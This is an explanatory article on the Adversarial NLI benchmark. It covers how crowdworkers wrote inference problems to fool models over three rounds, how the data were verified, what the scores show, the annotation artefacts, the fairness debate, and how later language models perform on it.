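# Adversarial NLI (ANLI): the dataset, its three rounds and its continuation on Dynabench

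## What is Adversarial NLI, and how were its examples collected?

Adversarial NLI (ANLI) is a dataset of about 169,000 short reasoning problems in English, which researchers use to train and test language models. Each problem pairs a passage with a statement, and the task is to say whether the statement is true, false or undetermined, given the passage. Yixin Nie of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and five co-authors, most of them at Facebook AI Research, built the dataset in 2019 and published it at the ACL conference in 2020. It is called "adversarial" because paid writers composed the problems to fool a working language model. They earned a bonus when the model answered wrong and other people confirmed the writer's answer.

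### The task

Researchers call this task natural language inference, or NLI. The passage is the context (many papers say "premise") and the statement is the hypothesis. The label is entailment, contradiction or neutral. When announcing the dataset, Meta AI (2020) illustrated the labels with the context that Socrates is a man and men are mortal. "Socrates is mortal" follows from this context, so its label is entailment. "Socrates is immortal" contradicts the context, so its label is contradiction. "Socrates is a philosopher" is neutral because, although it is true, the context doesn't establish whether it is.

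Background knowledge does count, though, so the labels depend more on ordinary judgement than on logic. In one ANLI problem, a motorcyclist collides with a lamppost, and the hypothesis that the lamppost was stationary is labelled entailment because lampposts don't typically move.

*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) argues that NLI is a good benchmark because it requires little besides understanding. Systems that translate or answer questions must also solve other hard problems, so it is difficult to tell how much of their success comes from understanding meaning. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) points out that NLI is also easy to score and makes sense to people with no training in linguistics, so researchers can collect examples in bulk.

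### Why the older datasets no longer sufficed

Two large datasets dominated the field before ANLI. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 pairs of sentences. Crowdworkers saw the caption of a photograph, but not the photograph, and wrote one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Williams, Nangia and Bowman built MultiNLI (MNLI) in nearly the same way, with 433,000 pairs drawn from ten genres of English, from telephone calls to travel guides. By late 2019 the best models scored above 90% on both datasets.

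Part of that success came from a flaw in how workers wrote the examples. People who have to write thousands of sentences fall back on habits, and those habits reveal the label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) named these patterns annotation artefacts in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. They trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses without the contexts, which should have made the task impossible. It labelled 67% of SNLI's test set and about 53% of MNLI's correctly, compared with around 35% for always choosing the most common label. Words such as "nobody", "no" and "never" were associated with contradiction, as was "cat", probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. Some habits seem to come from the instructions. "Animal" and "outdoors" were markers of entailment, and the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as a true caption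 for two dogs running through a field.

Gururangan and colleagues then split the SNLI test set by whether their classifier had succeeded. The best of three NLI models with access to the contexts scored 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. If anything, the second figure understates the models' ability, since the hard part consists of exactly those examples where the giveaway words mislead. It is still far above guessing, so the models were doing some inference, though less than their overall scores implied.

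The problem extended beyond two datasets. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) found that models that weren't shown the context clearly beat a baseline that always guesses the most common label on six of ten NLI datasets. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) also documents artefacts in hypotheses written by language models instead of crowdworkers. Models can still use the artefacts in SNLI, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) puts "not", "nobody" and "never" at the top of its list of words that signal contradiction.

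Removing these clues from a finished dataset is hard because deleting examples can create new ones. If every contradiction containing "no" is deleted, the word remains only in entailed and neutral hypotheses, so it becomes a clue against contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues suggested intervening earlier, for instance by having an adversarial system flag overused patterns while people are still writing the examples.

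The other worry was how quickly models were catching up with human performance on benchmarks. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh et al., 2018) introduced a suite of nine language tasks, including MNLI, in April 2018. In late May 2019, *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) put human performance on the suite at 87.1, when the best system scored 83.9. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun et al., 2019), which introduced a harder replacement, reported that the best system had reached 88.4 by early July. Models therefore passed the human baseline about fifteen months after GLUE appeared. Meta AI's announcement says they matched it in less than a year, which is slightly too short. The baseline was modest, since it came from non-experts who had practised on 20 examples per task, but a benchmark on which models have passed that level has little room left to distinguish good models from better ones.

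In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) set out to build a benchmark that would last longer and to test whether the models were as good as their scores.

### Builders and breakers

Their method has a precedent in software security. In *Build It, Break It, Fix It*, Ruef, Hicks and colleagues (2016) ran contests in which teams wrote programs to a specification, attacked one another's programs and then repaired their own. Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*, brought the format to language processing, without the repair stage. Some teams built systems for tasks such as classifying film reviews as favourable or not, and other teams made small changes to real sentences to find where the systems failed. For example, a team might replace "I love this movie!" with "I'm mad for this movie!", in the hope that the word "mad" would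 cause a crude classifier to label the review unfavourable.

The closest predecessor to ANLI shares two of its authors, Emily Dinan and Jason Weston. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) replaced the teams of researchers with crowdworkers, who tried to write messages that they considered offensive but that a classifier for offensive messages marked as safe. The researchers retrained the classifier on the successful messages and gave the workers the new version to attack, repeating this for three rounds of 1,000 messages each. Human attackers have an advantage over algorithmic ones because even a small edit can change a sentence's meaning, and a person will notice when it does.

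The final classifier reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, where 100 is perfect) of 67.6 on the adversarial test messages. A classifier trained on equally many messages that people had written with no model to beat reached 41.8. This comparison favors the final classifier, because the test messages came from the same process as its training data. On ordinarily written offensive messages, it scored lower than the other classifier, 83.7 against 88.0.

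### One round, step by step

Nie and colleagues called their version of the loop HAMLET, for Human-And-Model-in-the-Loop Enabled Training. In each round, writers try to fool a target model that has already been trained on existing NLI data.

A worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk receives a context and a target label. The interface avoids technical terms and requests a statement that is "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or neither, given the context. The worker writes a hypothesis that fits the target label but might lead the model to choose a different one. The interface then shows the model's probabilities for all three labels. If the model chose the target label, the worker tries again with the same context and label, using the probabilities to judge how close the last attempt came. The limit was five tries in Round 1 and ten in the later rounds. Once the model chooses a wrong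 label, the worker explains in a sentence or two why it might have failed.

This discourages shortcuts that worked in SNLI, where a worker could turn any caption into a contradiction by adding "not" and get paid. In ANLI the same trick tends not to fool the model, because a model trained on SNLI has learned to associate "not" with contradiction and will choose the right label. However, this only discourages patterns that the target model has learned, and Nie and colleagues acknowledge that some bias in people's phrasing remains.

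When the model's prediction differs from the writer's label, the writer may be the one who is wrong, so two other people verify the example. If both agree with the writer, the example is kept. If they disagree with each other, a third verifier breaks the tie.

One published example from Round 3 uses a news item about a goose that ran onto a rugby field during play, tussled with a player and left the pitch as the crowd chanted its name. The target label was entailment. The writer proposed that the crowd "believed they knew the name of the goose running on the field", and the model predicted neutral. The writer explained that people who chant a name must think they know it, and added that the word "believe" may have made the statement look ambiguous to the model. Both verifiers chose entailment, and the example went into the development set.

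Verifiers disagreed about other examples. In one from Round 2, the context defines melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. The hypothesis is that melee weapons are good for both kinds of fighting, and the target label was contradiction. The model predicted entailment. One verifier chose contradiction and another chose neutral, which is an understandable reading. A third verifier then settled the label as contradiction.

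The writer and the first two verifiers agreed about as much as SNLI's annotators did. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.72, 0.69 and 0.68 in the three rounds, against 0.70 for SNLI. The comparison somewhat favours ANLI, because its figures cover only examples that had passed verification.

At the end of the round, the researchers set aside new development and test sets, added the new training examples to the older data and trained a stronger model as the next target. Williams, Thrush and Kiela give an example of the intended effect. If the first model is weak on numbers, writers discover this and produce many numerical examples. The next model learns from them, so writers in the following round have to look for another weakness.

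### The three rounds

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | BERT-Large | RoBERTa-Large ensemble | RoBERTa-Large ensemble |
| Its training data | SNLI, MNLI | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, Round 1 | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, Rounds 1 and 2 |
| Source of contexts | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, formal speech, how-to guides, RTE5 |
| Number of contexts | 2,080 | 2,694 | 6,002 |
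| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Development examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Test examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

BERT is a language model Google released in 2018, and RoBERTa is Facebook's more thoroughly trained 2019 successor. FEVER is a fact-checking dataset, which the researchers recast as NLI by pairing each claim with its evidence. For Rounds 2 and 3, the researchers trained several copies of RoBERTa from different random starting points and picked one at random for each turn, so that a writer could not just learn the quirks of one model.

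The contexts are much longer than SNLI's captions, which average 14 words. In the first two rounds, they are Wikipedia passages of several sentences, taken from the question-answering dataset HotpotQA. Those in Round 1 are 250 to 600 characters long. To test whether models can handle unfamiliar kinds of text, Round 3 added news stories, children's books and other short fiction, transcripts of court proceedings and presidential debates, WikiHow instructions, and passages from RTE5, an older entailment challenge.

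Round 2 used a different model and more training data than Round 1, and Round 3 added new kinds of text and used a better-trained model. Because more than one thing changed each time, comparing rounds does not by itself isolate the effect of adversarial training data. The rounds also grew in size, partly because each verified error took more work to obtain from a better target model.

### What went into which set

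As usual, researchers train models on the training set, tune them on the development set, and use the test set for the final score. ANLI is unusual in that the three sets hold different kinds of examples.

| Outcome of an attempt | Destination |
|---|---|
| The model predicts the target label; nobody checks it | Training set only |
| The model errs; two verifiers confirm the writer's label | Training, development or test set |
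| The model errs; two verifiers agree on another label and overrule the writer | Training set only |
| The model errs; writer and verifiers reach no agreement | Discarded |

The target model therefore got every development and test example wrong, and people confirmed each error, so the BERT model used in Round 1 scores zero on that round's test set. The training sets also include examples that the target model labelled correctly, and these are the majority, according to *Natural Language Inference*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Potts. Only the writer and the model had agreed on the labels of these examples, so Nie and colleagues accept that the training data contain some errors.

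The training sets are also less balanced by label, with 42% of examples neutral and only 26% contradictions. The development and test sets are split almost evenly among the three labels, so random guessing gets about a third right.

Nie and colleagues also reserved a group of "exclusive" annotators, whose examples appear in the test sets but never in the training data. Earlier work by Geva and colleagues had indicated that a model can learn the habits of particular annotators and then score well on new examples by the same people without having learned the task. Comparing a model's score on the exclusive annotators' examples with its score on the whole test set gives an estimate of how much of its performance comes from familiarity with the annotators.

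## What did the three rounds show about the models of 2019?

Writers could still fool the best models of 2019, but it took more work after Round 1. In that round, 18.33% of the examples they wrote were verified errors, meaning that the target model answered wrong and other people confirmed the writer's label. The rate fell to 8.07% in Round 2 and was 8.60% in Round 3. The mean number of tries per context rose from 3.4 in Round 1 to 6.4 in Rounds 2 and 3. Nie and colleagues found this progress impressive, but thought models still had a long way to go if untrained people could beat them with relative ease.

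Part of the rise in the mean number of tries comes from Round 1's limit of five, which was lower than in later rounds. The median, which the limit distorts less, still rose from 2 to 4.

The writers' own mistakes also made up a larger share of the disagreements between writer and model in the later rounds. Before anyone checked the labels, the target model disagreed with the writer on 29.68%, 16.59% and 17.47% of examples in Rounds 1, 2 and 3. Verifiers confirmed about 62% of these apparent model errors in Round 1 but only about half in the later rounds, so a disagreement was weaker evidence of a model error when the model was better.

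The model improved on Wikipedia contexts in Round 3, but the round also introduced other genres, which raised the overall error rate. On Wikipedia contexts alone, the verified error rate was 6.92% and the mean number of tries was 7.4. These contexts also give the cleanest comparison between rounds, because the targets in Rounds 2 and 3 were both RoBERTa ensembles and differed mainly in whether they had trained on Round 2's data. With that data, the error rate fell by about a seventh. The much larger fall after Round 1 coincided with the switch from BERT to RoBERTa, so it is weak evidence for the value of adversarial training data.

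### Scores on the test sets

The table gives the percentage of test examples that each model labelled correctly. "All" means SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and the three ANLI training sets. XLNet, another large language model from 2019, was never one of the models that annotators tried to fool.

| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | All | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 | 90.4 |
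| XLNet | All | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 91.8 |
| RoBERTa | All | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI and MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 92.6 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | All | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 | 71.4 |

RoBERTa trained on ordinary data scored 92.6% on SNLI, but on Rounds 2 and 3 it scored below the 33% expected from guessing. Training on ANLI helped a great deal, but no model got much more than half of the examples right in those two rounds.

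The models trained on ANLI did worse on examples by the exclusive annotators, who wrote none of the training data. The fully trained RoBERTa scored 53.7 on the three test sets combined and 49.7 on the exclusive annotators' examples. The gap was 3.1 points for XLNet and 5.1 for BERT. Nie and colleagues call these differences negligible, which seems too generous. RoBERTa trained only on SNLI and MNLI did about equally well on both (31.1 and 31.4), so the exclusive annotators' examples were not simply harder. Some of the gain from training on ANLI probably comes from familiarity with its writers.

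### Why a model can score below chance

RoBERTa's scores of 25.4 and 22.1 fell below chance because of how the researchers selected the test examples.

Suppose that models A and B each answer 900 of 1,000 problems correctly, and that B misses 60 of the 100 problems A misses. On a test made of A's 100 errors, A scores zero and B scores 40%. If B shared only 20 of those errors, it would score 80% with the same overall accuracy. B could even be the worse model and still outscore A on this test. If it missed 150 of the original 1,000 problems, including 40 of the 100 that A missed, it would score 60%.

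BERT scored zero on Round 1 because every example had been selected for fooling it. The RoBERTa models targeted in Rounds 2 and 3 scored above zero because each example had to fool only one of several copies, and another copy might get it right. They still scored only 19.3 and 20.4 percent on their own rounds. Copies that differ only in their random starting points evidently share most of their errors, and Nie and colleagues concluded that writers had found weaknesses of this class of model, not just quirks of one copy.

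The effect also explains why XLNet beats RoBERTa on Rounds 2 and 3. With the same training data, RoBERTa is ahead on SNLI, on MNLI and, by 6.2 points, on Round 1, where BERT was the target. XLNet leads by 1.8 points on Round 2 and 3.9 on Round 3, where the target was RoBERTa. The RoBERTa in this comparison had trained on more data than the targets, but it started from the same pretrained model and seems to have kept some of the same weaknesses. With about a thousand examples per test set, the Round 2 gap alone could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the whole reversal, especially since Williams and colleagues found it again on the development sets with more models. In their results, RoBERTa, XLNet and BART (a Facebook model) tied at 74% on Round 1. On Round 3, RoBERTa came last of five models with 46%, while the others scored between 50% and 57%.

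The way examples were selected can also make one genre look easier than another. In the 2020 preprint of their study, Williams and colleagues describe Wikipedia as the least difficult genre and report that one of the Round 3 target models gave the correct label an average probability of 0.55 on Wikipedia text and at most 0.26 on any other genre. But most of the Wikipedia examples came from Rounds 1 and 2, when this model was not the target, whereas every example from the other genres had fooled the ensemble it belonged to.

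### Is such a test fair?

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) argues that a test built against one model may be unduly hard for that model and its relatives. Most of the evidence comes from automatic filtering rather than human writers. The researchers took four existing datasets and removed the test problems that simple classifiers could easily solve using a chosen model's internal representations. They did this with 18 different models. Filters built on stronger models made the tests harder for nearly every model, but the ranking of models changed with the choice of filter. No model rose in the ranking when the filter was built on the same pretrained model, and all but the weakest, which had no room to fall, dropped several places.

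Phang and colleagues' smaller experiment on ANLI had a similar result. They trained a range of models on SNLI and MNLI and tested them on ANLI's development sets. On Rounds 2 and 3, most models performed at chance, the largest versions of Microsoft's newer DeBERTa did better, and RoBERTa-Large was markedly below chance. They interpret this result cautiously because ANLI had used only two target models. They advise researchers to evaluate many models and not to measure a dataset's difficulty with the model it was built to fool.

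Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, point out that a new model can top the leaderboard on such a test by making different errors from the target model, even if it makes no fewer. The test misses the new errors because it excludes problems the target got right. A developer could even seek this advantage by avoiding the target's pretraining data. For the same reason, the test can entirely omit skills that the target has already mastered, although they are still part of understanding language.

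Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) reply in *Dynabench*, their paper on the platform where ANLI's collection later continued. They accept that the data may depend too heavily on the target model and propose using several different architectures as targets at once. Rounds 2 and 3 used ensembles, but all the models in them were RoBERTa.

Building a test from the errors of several models is fair to those models but still favours new ones. In the invented example, where A and B share 60 of every 100 errors, a test made up half of A's errors and half of B's gives each model zero on its own half and 40% on the other, or 20% overall. An equally good model C that shares 60 errors with each would score 40%. Kiela and colleagues concede that they can't account for future models, and hope that a varied set of good models is a reasonable approximation. Phang and colleagues add that, in their filtering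 experiments, mixing models would not stop hard filters from favouring examples on which human annotators disagree. ANLI is partly protected from this problem because verifiers had to confirm each label.

Kiela and colleagues also note that ANLI results do not differ dramatically between models. This is accurate enough to support the claim that Rounds 2 and 3 were hard for the models of 2019, since XLNet also did badly even though it was never a target. But a gap of a few points between RoBERTa and a rival on those rounds is poor evidence that the rival is better.

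### What training on ANLI taught the models

Nie and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples were more useful as training data than ordinary ones, or whether the models had improved only because they had more data. They trained one RoBERTa model on all of SNLI and MNLI, about 943,000 examples, and another on a set of the same size in which ANLI's roughly 163,000 examples replaced some of those from SNLI and MNLI.

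| Development set | SNLI and MNLI only | With ANLI swapped in |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 48.0 | 73.3 |
| Round 2 | 24.8 | 42.4 |
| Round 3 | 31.1 | 40.5 |
| SNLI | 93.2 | 93.3 |
| MNLI (same genres / new genres) | 90.8 / 90.6 | 90.8 / 90.7 |

Swapping in ANLI data greatly improved performance on ANLI without meaningfully reducing it on SNLI or MNLI. The paper reports that the adversarial data also improved performance on those two datasets, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The differences are at most 0.1 points, and in a second comparison with smaller training sets they ranged from a loss of 0.2 to a gain of 0.5.

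Even those gains mostly did not carry over to later rounds. BERT is the clearest example because it was not a target after Round 1. Trained on SNLI and MNLI, it scored 28.8 on the Round 3 test set. Adding Round 1's training data raised the score to 29.3, and adding Round 2's raised it to 33.4, about what random guessing would achieve. It reached 46.1 only when it was trained on Round 3's own data.

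Results on outside tests were similarly mixed. Naik and colleagues' 2018 NLI stress tests use rules to construct problems around a single difficulty, such as antonyms or misspellings. Nie and colleagues compared RoBERTa with and without ANLI in its training data, after tuning both on each test's development set. Adding ANLI raised accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62.1 to 80.6, and on antonyms from 81.6 to 85.9 in one version of the test and from 77.2 to 82.1 in the other. Accuracy on negation changed by at most 0.3 points and accuracy on word overlap fell slightly, although Nie and colleagues list both among the areas where ANLI was particularly useful. On the hard part of SNLI, where the giveaway words mislead, accuracy went from 84.5 to 84.7.

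### How much did the models use the context?

The most awkward result for ANLI is in the last row of the first table. A RoBERTa model that was never given the contexts scored 46.3 on Round 2 and 42.8 on Round 3, within three points of the full model. On Round 1 the full model was 24 points ahead, so it clearly used the context there.

On ANLI's test sets, the best models could not outperform one that sees only the hypothesis. Nie and colleagues considered two explanations, that the test examples were very difficult or that the training data were bad. To rule out the second, they trained RoBERTa on ANLI alone and tested it on MNLI. It scored about 86%, matching BERT trained on SNLI and MNLI. They concluded that the difficulty of the test sets explained the result.

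The MNLI result shows that models can learn inference from the training data. A hypothesis-only model with the same training reached 52% to 55% on MNLI, so seeing the context added more than 30 points. This doesn't explain why a hypothesis-only model does so well on ANLI. The paper describes its performance as poor and slightly above chance, but on Round 2 it scored 13 points above chance, while the full model scored less than 16 points above. The hypotheses must contain clues to their labels. These clues differ from the familiar ones in SNLI and MNLI, because a hypothesis-only model trained on those datasets did no better than chance, scoring 33.1, 29.4 and 32.2 on the three rounds.

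Selecting examples that fooled the target model may itself have created some of the new clues. A model that associates "not" with contradiction is seldom fooled by contradictions containing the word, so few of them end up among the successful examples, and "not" may become a clue against contradiction there. The score of 29.4, a little below chance, is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

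So both readings can be right. The contexts in Rounds 2 and 3 were too hard for RoBERTa to use well, and the hypotheses contained clues to the answer. Equal scores don't prove that the two models solved the same examples, but they mean a score in the mid-forties on these rounds is little evidence that a model understands the context.

### Which inferences fooled the models?

For the original paper, an expert tagged 500 development examples per round with the kinds of inference they required. Williams and colleagues later extended this to all 3,200 development examples, which took one linguist several hundred hours. They used a tag only if a person would need that kind of inference to reach the label, and an example could have several tags.

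| Kind of inference | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: outside facts, plausibility, parts and wholes | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |
| Basic: word meaning, negation, comparison, idiom | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Numerical: quantities, dates, ages | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Tricky: wordplay, rearranged syntax, implied meaning | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
| Reference: pronouns, names, family relations | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |

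One Round 2 example combines several of these. The context describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 film with the same title, and the hypothesis is that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old. The label is entailment, which was correct in 2019 if the reader takes the title to mean both films. In a Round 3 story, Greg gives "all the information he felt comfortable sharing" in a survey. The hypothesis that he gave some of it is labelled a contradiction because "some" usually suggests "not all", though a logician would call it an entailment.

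Reasoning is the largest category, but its tags are also the least certain. A second expert tagged 300 of the examples and agreed with the first on whether to use the reasoning tag only 59.1% of the time, when tossing a coin would give 50%. They agreed on the numerical tag 88.6% of the time.

Round 3's wider range of genres explains the fall in numerical examples better than improvement in the model does. The original paper gives Round 3's numerical share as 17% in its text and 10% in its table, but the full annotation puts it at 20.3%. Numerical inferences occur in 39.7% of all Wikipedia examples, 17.2% of news examples and 3.5% of fiction. Combining the Wikipedia figure, which covers all three rounds, with the shares for Rounds 1 and 2 gives a numerical share of about 40% for Round 3's Wikipedia examples. So on the same kind of text, numerical examples made up as large a share of those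 that fooled the model as before. This is compatible with the better stress-test scores, because a model can make fewer errors of every kind while the proportions stay the same.

These percentages describe only the attacks that worked. Nobody tagged the examples that the models got right, so the percentages aren't failure rates, and a common type may just be one that writers often tried. Williams and colleagues came closer to measuring difficulty by recording how much probability five fully trained models gave the correct label. All five did best on numerical examples, but the differences were small. RoBERTa's average ranged only from 0.53 on reference to 0.59 on numbers, so it still had similar trouble with every kind of inference in ANLI.

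## How do later models score, and what does a score mean?

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight language models on ANLI in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, and the best, Grok 4.7, averaged 77.9% accuracy over the three rounds. The RoBERTa model that Nie and colleagues trained on ANLI averaged 56.1%. It is hard to say what the 22% of problems that Grok 4.7 got wrong consists of, partly because nobody seems to have measured human accuracy on the same test.

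### Scores since 2020

The first large language models scored barely above chance. Unlike RoBERTa, they were not trained specifically for the task and worked from a prompt, which might include a few solved examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, whose largest version closed almost half the gap between chance and the best trained model on Round 3, which works out to about 40% accuracy. The smaller versions were all at chance. For Round 2, *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports only 34% to 35% for the largest GPT-3 and 39.7% for a model three times its size.

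By 2024 the best models scored well above chance. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six Llama and Mistral models on Round 3's development set. Including one solved example in the prompt improved scores greatly, and the gains levelled off at around ten examples, but not even Llama 3.1 405B scored above 70%. These were base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, and they had to pick a label without working through the problem first.

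In *Pushing the boundary on Natural Language Inference* (2025), Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues had a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B, write out its reasoning before answering. It scored 79.8%, 70.8% and 66.1% on the three test sets. After further training on ANLI problems, it scored 83.9%, 75.1% and 72.2%, an average of 77.1%. Grok 4.7 had about the same average a year and a half later, and its developer has not disclosed any such training.

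The table gives Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's results, with MNLI for comparison.

| Model | Developer | ANLI, average of rounds | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 77.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | 75.2 | 88.9 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 71.4 | 81.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | 63.6 | 80.7 |
| OLMo 3 32B | Allen Institute for AI | 61.6 | 89.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 57.7 | 74.2 |
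| RoBERTa, trained on the task | Facebook | 56.1 | 87.8 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | Meta | 55.6 | 67.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Allen Institute for AI | 51.4 | 88.8 |

These figures probably understate what current models can do. They leave out the strongest public models of late 2026, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Each model was given one fixed prompt with no solved examples and had to answer in one word. Only Grok 4.7 reasoned before answering, because its reasoning can't be turned off. It was tested on only 400 items per task, so its small lead over Qwen3.8-27B could be due to chance.

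Some of the low scores also reflect the test's format more than the model's ability at inference. Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same answer to 56% of Round 1's problems, although each label is right for only a third of them. Giving OLMo 3 32B five solved examples raised its average by nearly three points, after a correction for overusing one label.

*The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, 2026) found a similar benefit from examples on Round 3 for six open models from the Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 families. The models scored between 45.5 and 61.5 without examples, and the best score with examples was 66.8, for Gemma 3 27B. These are macro-F1 scores, which average performance over the three labels and don't translate directly into accuracy. They are also slightly inflated, because the paper reports the best of several prompt designs for each model.

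Comparisons with RoBERTa slightly favor all the newer models, because none of ANLI's examples were written to fool them. The rounds have still kept their order of difficulty, with Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo 3 32B both scoring highest on Round 1 and lowest on Round 3.

### Deleting the nouns

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis mainly wanted to know whether models need the same words that people need to choose the label. They deleted every noun from the context and hypothesis, then asked models for the label. The hypothesis about the rugby crowd and the goose would become "The believed they knew the of the running on the". The test comes from *NLI Data Sanity Check* (Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues, 2021). The smaller models of that time kept much of their accuracy on MNLI, although people found many of the stripped problems difficult or impossible.

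Because models start from different scores, the researchers calculate how much of its lead over guessing each one keeps:

retained share = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) ÷ (accuracy with nouns − chance)

RoBERTa, for example, scored 73.5% on Round 1 with nouns and 46.5% without them. Chance is 33.3%, so it kept 13.2 of its 40.2 points above chance, or 33%.

Every system that answered directly kept far more on MNLI (36% to 72%) than on ANLI (14% to 29%, averaged over the rounds). Size made little difference. OLMo 3 32B kept 70% on MNLI and 19% on ANLI, while the 7B version, trained on the same data, kept 68% and 14%.

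The likely reason is that many of MNLI's annotation artefacts are words such as "not" and "never", which remain when the nouns are removed. To check, the researchers trained a simple classifier on MNLI's hypotheses alone, then compared models' results on the problems it solved and those it didn't. Without nouns, OLMo 3 32B's score fell 7.5 points less on the problems the classifier solved. When the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which removed the negations, the score fell more on those problems than on the others. Qwen3.8-27B and OLMo 3 7B showed the same pattern, but the hosted models mostly didn't, so on MNLI itself the evidence for this explanation comes from three models.

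The researchers got stronger evidence from new problems. They took sentences added to Wikipedia since September 2026 and had two other language models write hypotheses for them. Some hypotheses imitated MNLI, while others followed instructions that ruled out the best-known clues, such as negation in contradictions. When nouns were removed from the problems, all eight language models kept more of their performance on the MNLI imitations (50% to 75%) than on the other set (37% to 57%). None of the eight models could have seen either set before, so memory can't explain the difference.

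This is good evidence that MNLI's artefacts inflate its scores and that ANLI has fewer artefacts of the same kind. It is weaker evidence that ANLI has few clues of any kind, because ANLI may depend more on nouns, as its problems are full of names, dates and quantities. Deleting the numbers reduced the four open models' lead over chance by at most 4% on MNLI, but by about 30% on ANLI.

ANLI looks worse when the whole context is deleted. GPT-4o then kept 37% of its lead on ANLI, compared with 26% on MNLI. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Muse Glimmer 30B also kept more on ANLI, while Qwen3.8-27B and the two OLMo models kept less. GPT-4o's figure corresponds to an accuracy of roughly 47% from the hypotheses alone, close to what RoBERTa scored in 2019 after training on them. Some of this accuracy may come from knowledge, since a model that has learned when a film came out can sometimes label a statement about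 the film correctly without the passage. Some probably comes from the wording of the hypotheses, since the simple hypothesis-only classifier scored 42% to 43% on each ANLI round, though it reached 54.3% on MNLI.

Grok 4.7 is the exception. With the nouns removed, it kept 38% on ANLI and 43% on MNLI, a much smaller difference than for any other system. Reasoning might help a model reconstruct missing nouns from the rest of a long passage, but the evidence comes from one model on a few hundred problems, and nobody has yet repeated the test with other reasoning models.

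### Have the models already seen the problems?

ANLI has been public since 2019, so later models may have been trained on its test problems. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the published training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of the OLMo models they tested, for runs of 13 words from each problem. They found the contexts of 72% of Round 1's problems, 71% of Round 2's and 34% of Round 3's. The high rates in the first two rounds are unsurprising, since those rounds use only Wikipedia. Among hypotheses long enough to check, the search found only 10 of 273 in Round 1, 5 of 218 in Round 2 and 3 of 228 in Round 3.

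A model that has seen a context but not the hypothesis still has to work out the label. Familiarity with the contexts also doesn't explain the order of difficulty, because the contexts in Rounds 1 and 2 are equally familiar, yet OLMo 3 32B scores 13 points lower on Round 2. However, the search covers one developer's data and would miss paraphrased or reformatted copies.

Madaan and colleagues trained two Llama-style models from scratch so they could check the training data directly. They compared scores on the full Round 3 development set with scores on the part that overlapped least with the training data, and found virtually no inflation. The result is less informative for ANLI than for the other datasets they studied, because almost every ANLI example shared at least one run of eight words with the training data. That left very few examples that counted as clean under the strictest definition.

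Neither study can rule out leakage in models with undisclosed training data, such as GPT-4o and Grok 4.7. Miralles-González and colleagues therefore rely most on comparisons between models that share the same base. Their four-to-six-point gains from extra training hold in these comparisons. Leakage would inflate scores, so it can't explain why the best models still miss a fifth of the problems.

### Why do the best models still make mistakes?

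Some of the labels are wrong. The linguist who tagged all 3,200 development examples for Williams and colleagues disagreed with the label on 3.3% of Round 1, 2.5% of Round 2 and 2.2% of Round 3. In one such example, the context explains how to limbo, and the hypothesis that limbo is a type of dance is labelled neutral.

The linguist also marked about 3% of examples as ambiguous. Some of these depend on the date. For example, a 2012 television film is "7 years old this year" only if the year is 2019. Such problems get worse as the dataset ages. A model that uses 2026 as the current year should reject the hypothesis that the two *Toolbox Murders* films are 41 and 15 years old, since they would be 48 and 22, but the dataset still counts that answer as a mistake.

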